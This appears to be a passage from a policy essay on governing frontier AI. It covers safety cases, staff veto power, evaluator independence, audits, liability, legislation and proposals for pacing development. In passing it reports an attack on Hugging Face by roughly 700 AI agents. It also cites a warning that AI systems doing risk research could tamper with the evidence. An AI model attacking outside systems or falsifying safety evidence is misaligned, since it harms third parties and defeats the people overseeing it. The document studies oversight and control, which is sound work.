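Every safety case contains predictions, which the company can check once people are using the model. Suppose the weapons case assumed that safeguards stop 95% of attackers, and testers later find that they stop only 80%. The risk is then four times what the company approved. The company should treat the approval as expired and restrict the model until it has fixed the safeguards or made a new case.

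Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises to keep its safeguards as described or report the changes. It has also published some of its lapses. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The second lapse was more serious because it could have made a dangerous model look safe. Checks like these take little effort, but they need to happen much more often. If Anthropic had sent its filters a forbidden request every day, it would have found the eleven-month gap in them almost immediately.

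The company should also practice withdrawing a model. Netflix runs software that randomly shuts down its servers during working hours, so its engineers know that the service can survive a failure. An AI company could switch off one of its models for ten minutes every few months, without warning the staff who would have to do it. Some customers would complain, but the test would be worth it to confirm that the company can switch a model off.

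### People who can stop the work

These steps will do little good if the person who sees the danger cannot act on it. Morton Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying Challenger's launch, but their managers overruled them. A safety team should be able to halt a run first and explain afterwards, and only someone outside the product teams should be able to restart it.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts comes close to giving a team the power to stop a run. That power should not depend on an automated alert, though, because the monitor may miss the worst problems. If a run costs $5 million a day and the team wrongly stops it three times a year for two days each time, the company loses $30 million, which is tolerable for a company that raises tens of billions.

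Car factories offer some evidence that workers use such a power sensibly. In 1984 Toyota took over one of General Motors' worst plants, in Fremont, California, and ran it with mostly the same workers. Anyone on the line could now stop it by pulling a cord. Within about two years, the plant was making some of General Motors' best cars. Toyota changed much else, so the cord doesn't explain all of the improvement, but workers clearly didn't stop the line so often that they ruined the plant.

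A company also needs to hear from staff who have no such power. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously and to more than one person, promises to protect them from retaliation, and tells the board about the reports every quarter. It also promises not to use agreements that stop people from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see its risk reports unredacted, so they can object if the published version is misleading. But an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report, so the company should accept complaints about the policy too.

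Such promises matter because companies have behaved badly before. In May 2024, Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI then apologized and dropped the practice.

Paying people who report wrongdoing also seems to help. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds studied in health care, where informants could often collect a share of the money the government recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. A developer could offer rewards for finding serious flaws in a safety case, as software companies do for security flaws.

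### Pay

Most people who judge safety at AI companies own shares in them. Someone with $10 million in shares loses $1 million if refusing approval lowers the share price by 10%. They may sincerely believe this doesn't influence them, but people are bad at noticing their own biases, and refusing approval nearly always requires judging unclear evidence.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had always chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things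 at once, and an auditor's fee is different from an employee's shares, but the results suggest that honest judgment depends heavily on who pays the person making it.

A developer could replace company shares with cash, or with a fund that follows the whole stock market, for the people who judge whether its models are safe, and ban bonuses tied to a launch. If 50 people would otherwise get $2 million each in shares every year, this would cost $100 million a year, about 0.13% of what Anthropic raised in November. The new pay should match the full value of the shares, because if safety staff earned less than their colleagues, the best of them might move to teams that make models more capable.

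No frontier developer is known to pay its safety staff this way. Anthropic requires that outside reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company, and it would be reasonable to apply the same rule to the employees whose approval counts most. A founder who is also chief executive is the hardest case. Nobody expects founders to give up their shares, which is a good reason for someone else to have a veto. Even people without shares face other pressures, since they still want their friends to like them and their employer to succeed.

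### How much to spend on safety

A company could promise a fixed share of its budget to safety instead of arguing about each precaution. In 2023, researchers including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, called on large AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For a company that spends $30 billion a year on AI research, a third would be $10 billion, the same as the cost of the precaution in the earlier calculation.

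OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Fortune reported the following May that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that amount. By then, OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Outsiders know very little about what companies spend now. OpenAI has published a rare figure, 20% for monitoring, but this is a share of the computing power used by the monitored models, not of the research budget. If those models used 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring them would take another 6%.

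A company can easily promise to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety research and then fake the figure. It could count teaching a chatbot to refuse rude requests, or work that mainly makes a model more useful. A fixed share also gives the company no reason to spend the money well. Companies should still publish their shares and list what they counted, because a fall from 15% to 5% would be informative even if people disagreed about the definition of safety research. A promise of computing power for a named team is harder to fake than a promise of money for "safety".

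### If nobody can make a strong case

One objection to this procedure is that nobody can deliver what it asks for. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Touzet and colleagues argue that the models are too opaque for the firm guarantees that engineers give in other industries. Anthropic also warns in its July policy that AI systems may end up doing much of the research behind a risk assessment, and could then tamper with the evidence. The outline for M would fail at the first row for a model that capable.

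The other objection is that paperwork can replace thought. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. An independent adviser approved the safety case anyway.

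A company can reduce this danger by paying a second team to argue that the model is unsafe, and by publishing how often reviews change decisions. If 20 reviews in a row have changed nothing, either the models were all fine or the reviewers weren't checking carefully. But no procedure can guarantee careful thought, and a bad safety case is probably worse than none because it gives people false confidence.

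There are two answers to the first objection. One is that nobody should build a model if nobody can make a strong case for it. A nuclear operator that cannot show its reactor is safe doesn't get a license, however hard the analysis is. This answer is simple and gives companies a strong reason to improve their methods. But it has the drawbacks of delay that developers point to, and a company that stopped alone might achieve little.

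The other answer is that a weaker standard is defensible for now. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, defends the move away from hard commitments and notes that the company had always been free to revise them if its rivals made no similar ones. Koessler and colleagues also want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them. On this view, a company should reduce the risk as far as it reasonably can, tell the public what it doesn't know, and go ahead if the benefits seem worth the remaining risk.

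The weaker standard is reasonable when people could stop and repair the worst failure they can foresee, and the safeguards would hold even if the model misbehaved. A well-isolated coding agent that can't reach the weights may meet both conditions. AI systems that design and train their successors with little human checking do not, because a hidden fault could pass to every later model before anyone noticed it. The stricter standard is better for those systems, and a company should say before it reaches that stage what evidence would change its mind. Until then, any company using the weaker standard should admit that it is accepting a risk it can't measure, and explain why. Anthropic already promises to explain in each risk report whether the benefits justify the risks, and its competitors could make the same promise now.

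## Inspection, law and limits on pace

Any frontier developer could adopt stopping rules, safety cases and a head of safety with a veto on its own. But it could not prove to the public that it follows them, or make its rivals do the same. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's November essay argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

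A company that slows down alone may also lose the customers and staff that give it influence over other companies. Rivals could instead slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support.

Such an agreement would also be easy to break, so it would need inspectors. Suppose four companies promise to wait three months before training their next models. One that secretly starts on the first day gains three months on the others, which may not find out until it releases the model. Even a company willing to keep the promise has to worry that it is the only one doing so.

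### Inspectors inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Amodei took the idea from banking. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. The examiners read internal documents and question staff, and the regulator can order changes based on what they find. The bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away.

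Even examiners with these powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

Anthropic was the first to embed outside evaluators. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is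 reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. METR does fairly well on all four, despite Anthropic's redactions in November. But six people cannot read everything a company of this size produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice.

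OpenAI has been less generous. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements the company announced on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Apollo has a team of six for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. This is a serious gap, because an outsider reading those messages might have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI overlooked before the attack on Hugging Face.

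| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses them** | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **What they cannot see** | Very little | Customer data, privileged documents, model architecture | Internal messages; staff only with approval or OpenAI's involvement |
| **What the public learns** | Almost nothing, because reports are confidential | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions OpenAI requests |
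| **Who can order changes** | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI's terms include some safeguards. It may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also often approves the individual members of these teams. OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

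The public learns more from METR than from bank examiners, but examiners have legal power that METR lacks. An AI developer that dislikes its evaluators' conclusions can decline to invite them back, and no American law prevents this.

### Audits and who pays for them

Investors rely on a company's accounts although they never see its ledgers, because an outside auditor has examined them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want something similar for safety. They define four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far to trust an audit:

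- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors mostly examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- At level 2, they see more private information and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company was seriously deceiving them.

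Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since an audit of an AI system can be out of date within days. The plan is sensible, though some co-authors work for groups that assess AI companies and would presumably get more work from it.

Under this proposal, auditors would check a company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. If all three standards are weak, a company can pass the audit while taking a very large risk. A financial audit has the same limitation, since it can show that a company reported its debts correctly but not that it borrowed a reasonable amount.

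Inspectors also have a conflict of interest when the companies they inspect pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Congress created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. Accenture may do the job honestly, but Anthropic should have chosen an evaluator with less to lose by displeasing it.

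California passed the first American rules for AI auditors in September 2026. Auditors will have to register with the state and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that the laws do not require developers to have audits, although having one may reduce a developer's legal liability. Nine days after the rules passed, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to recommend ways to go further. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the options include requiring every frontier company to have verifiers on site and an emergency shutoff that the verifiers would test regularly.

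### Inspection by rivals

The accident at Three Mile Island damaged every American nuclear company. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because the companies realized that a careless competitor could put them all out of business.

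INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors are engineers on loan from other nuclear companies, so they know the work and are hard to mislead. They grade the plant from 1 to 5, and the companies' chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, in front of peers whose opinion they care about. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

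None of this would have been enough without a regulator. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been warning the owner about the plant for years, with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the top executives soon left. INPO found problems that a government inspector might have missed, but the company took its warnings seriously only once the NRC was keeping the plant closed.

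Some AI leaders like the idea. Live Science reports that Musk has suggested peer review before the release of advanced models, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body similar to the one that American stockbrokers run for themselves. But AI companies compete with each other, while most nuclear companies in 1979 were local monopolies. An engineer from Chicago could inspect a reactor in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would help take its customers, whereas an OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks examining how Anthropic trains its models would learn a lot that could help OpenAI compete. Rivals could still inspect things that reveal little about how a company builds its models, such as whether the monitors are switched on during tests.

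Critics also worry that such a body would become a cartel, using safety as an excuse to slow newcomers. This is a good reason for a government to approve the body's rules and read its reports.

### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator knows what precautions to demand. California is testing this approach. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

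Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as a violation, the total would be $1.75 million, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state's other demands matter much more. It wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question, monitor its models and test them in secure environments. If the state wins, other developers will have a strong reason to adopt the same monitoring and testing before anyone sues them.

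Liability works poorly for the largest accidents because a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused an accident that killed a million people, the harm would be $10 trillion at $10 million per death. A precaution that costs $3 billion and reduces the chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so the company ought to buy it. But its shareholders can lose only $1 trillion, so the precaution is worth just $1 billion to them, and they would rather take the risk.

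Insurance can help with smaller accidents, since an insurer that expects to pay will inspect its customer and charge more for unsafe practices. However, some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly and to buy AI only from frontier companies with explicit coverage.

If an accident at any American reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers, every nuclear operator has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The total available is about $16 billion. This gives each company a financial reason to care how the others behave. If six AI companies each pledged $50 billion to a similar fund, it could compensate for 30,000 deaths at $10 million each. That would cover a terrible cyberattack but not a pandemic, and no fund could compensate anyone for extinction.

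Amodei wants new regulation to leave existing liability in place, so that a careless company would have to pay even if it had followed the rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

### Proposals to slow down

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The employees' letter in July asked for the tools to do this. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Another commenter liked the idea of a speed limit but did not know how anyone would measure the speed.

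Amodei proposed three steps in September: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then talks with governments such as China's. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

His November essay sets out five principles for a law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The first would require companies to assess risks when they start to train a model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. Under the second, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block any training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk.

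Under the newest idea, a speed limit, a company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits'*, Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a reactor that slows the chain reaction.

Suppose the first model takes 180 days to build and each one then halves the time needed for the next. (Real training runs could not shrink this quickly, because they need a certain amount of computing.) If no work on the next model happens during the wait, the timetable looks like this:

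| Wait after each model | Time to build five models | Time to build the next five | Most models possible per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 349 days | 11 days | No limit |
| 14 days | 405 days | 81 days | 26 |
| 75 days | 649 days | 386 days | About 5 |

The wait matters little at first but a lot if progress accelerates sharply, when people would most need time to study each model. In practice the company could keep using its older models during the wait, so the delay would be smaller than this.

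InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Two weeks is probably enough to find an obvious fault but not a well-hidden one. According to Common Dreams (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks that even 60 to 90 days would be too fast and that nothing in the essay would prevent a dramatic acceleration. His objection is fair, because a speed limit restricts how often a company may take a risk but not how large the risk may be.

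The fifth principle, which comes closer to a limit on risk, would let regulators stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain levels of ability unless its safeguards had improved to match. But Amodei leaves the levels to a qualified agency and suggests no figures. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can set them. They argue that scientists don't know how to judge reliably how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval could end as "safety-washing", with companies taking the same risks with regulators' endorsement.

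### The White House Accord

On September 29, six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. This is a reasonable outline, and the committee would help a head of safety if the chief executive wanted to overrule them. But the document creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message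 to the companies as "police yourselves". It also sets no common method of testing, and the companies choose their own auditors, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

Even so, the Accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

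### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a limit on risk. Companies that sign it have to define in advance which risks from their most capable models they will accept, and should not go ahead with a model whose risks exceed those limits. But each company writes its own criteria, and can base them on what a model can do instead of the probability of harm. Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code is binding, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the law.

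California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report certain serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* summarizes. Its definition of an incident may be too narrow, since Newsom has asked his experts about adding cases like the attack on Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The state legislature first passed a version that would have forbidden releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only if lawmakers brought it closer to California's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both as transparency laws and asks for something more like aviation regulation.

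The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If breaking a rule gained the company three months on its rivals, the California fine would be worth paying. Anthropic proposed in June that American penalties should also depend on global revenue and rise with each violation.

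Congress is considering several AI bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the original version would also have overridden state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues compare the FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act.

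| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of developers | Does it limit risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Controls, outside auditor, board committee | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports | Yes, but each company sets the limit |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published framework, incident reports | No, mainly disclosure |
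| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed | Published framework, incident reports | No, mainly disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Risk plans, incident reports, outside review | Partly: government could block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Yes, case by case |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended acts | Yes, and possibly a limit on pace |
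| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | No superintelligence, and a pause until rules exist | Yes, by prohibition |

Disclosure is still useful because it lets critics see a company's framework and object to it. But if a company published an honest estimate that its next model had a 1% chance of killing millions of people, neither state's law would clearly stop it from going ahead.

The federal government already reviews some models before release, under a voluntary framework that followed an executive order in June. The government has kept the framework secret, so nobody outside the process knows what standard it applies. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Britain's regulators recognized in 1988 that worried people deserve an accurate account.

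### The case against slowing down

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has called talk of a slowdown a distraction. He has argued before that AI becomes safer when many people develop and test it in the open. Open testing often does help with ordinary software faults. Nvidia sells most of the chips that the slowdown would leave idle, but that interest doesn't make his argument wrong. A stronger objection is that outsiders could not have tested the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

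Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and argues that strict rules would help China catch up. The second point deserves a response, because two 75-day waits a year could delay American companies by up to five months, most of their lead over China if that lead is only six months. Amodei proposes slowing China down too, by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centers and guarding models against theft. According to The Indian Express, he hopes that a longer lead over the next three to five years would give both countries room to negotiate, starting with narrow agreements such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. China might instead conclude that the United States wants to win before it negotiates. But Amodei says the two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

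Arms control offers a model for inspection on a larger scale. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has pointed to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a loose precedent. Under that treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. Training runs are much harder to count than missiles, but the largest runs need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide.

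Smaller companies fear that regulation will favor large ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, says that rules written for companies with large legal teams will keep everyone else out, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). A law can deal with much of the first problem by exempting small companies. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and only their larger models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also favors regulating large developers as companies, as American law does with insurers, partly because any definition of a dangerous model soon goes out of date.

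Some evidence supports the suspicion that incumbents will write the rules for themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework gave much more detail on how it would override state laws than on how anyone would measure danger. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says this is the only federal bill the company has backed. Amodei has since promised to make a stronger law one of his top priorities. Congress can test that promise by putting his five principles into a bill and asking Anthropic to support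 it.

Representative Greg Casar thinks all of this is too timid. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules. A ban has an advantage if Westover and Sheffield are right, because regulators who can't tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one shouldn't approve either. Deciding what to forbid is difficult, though. A summary of the bill defined superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", which today's models do at some tasks but not others. Supporters would also have to persuade other countries to adopt the ban, and would need inspectors to check that nobody was breaking it.
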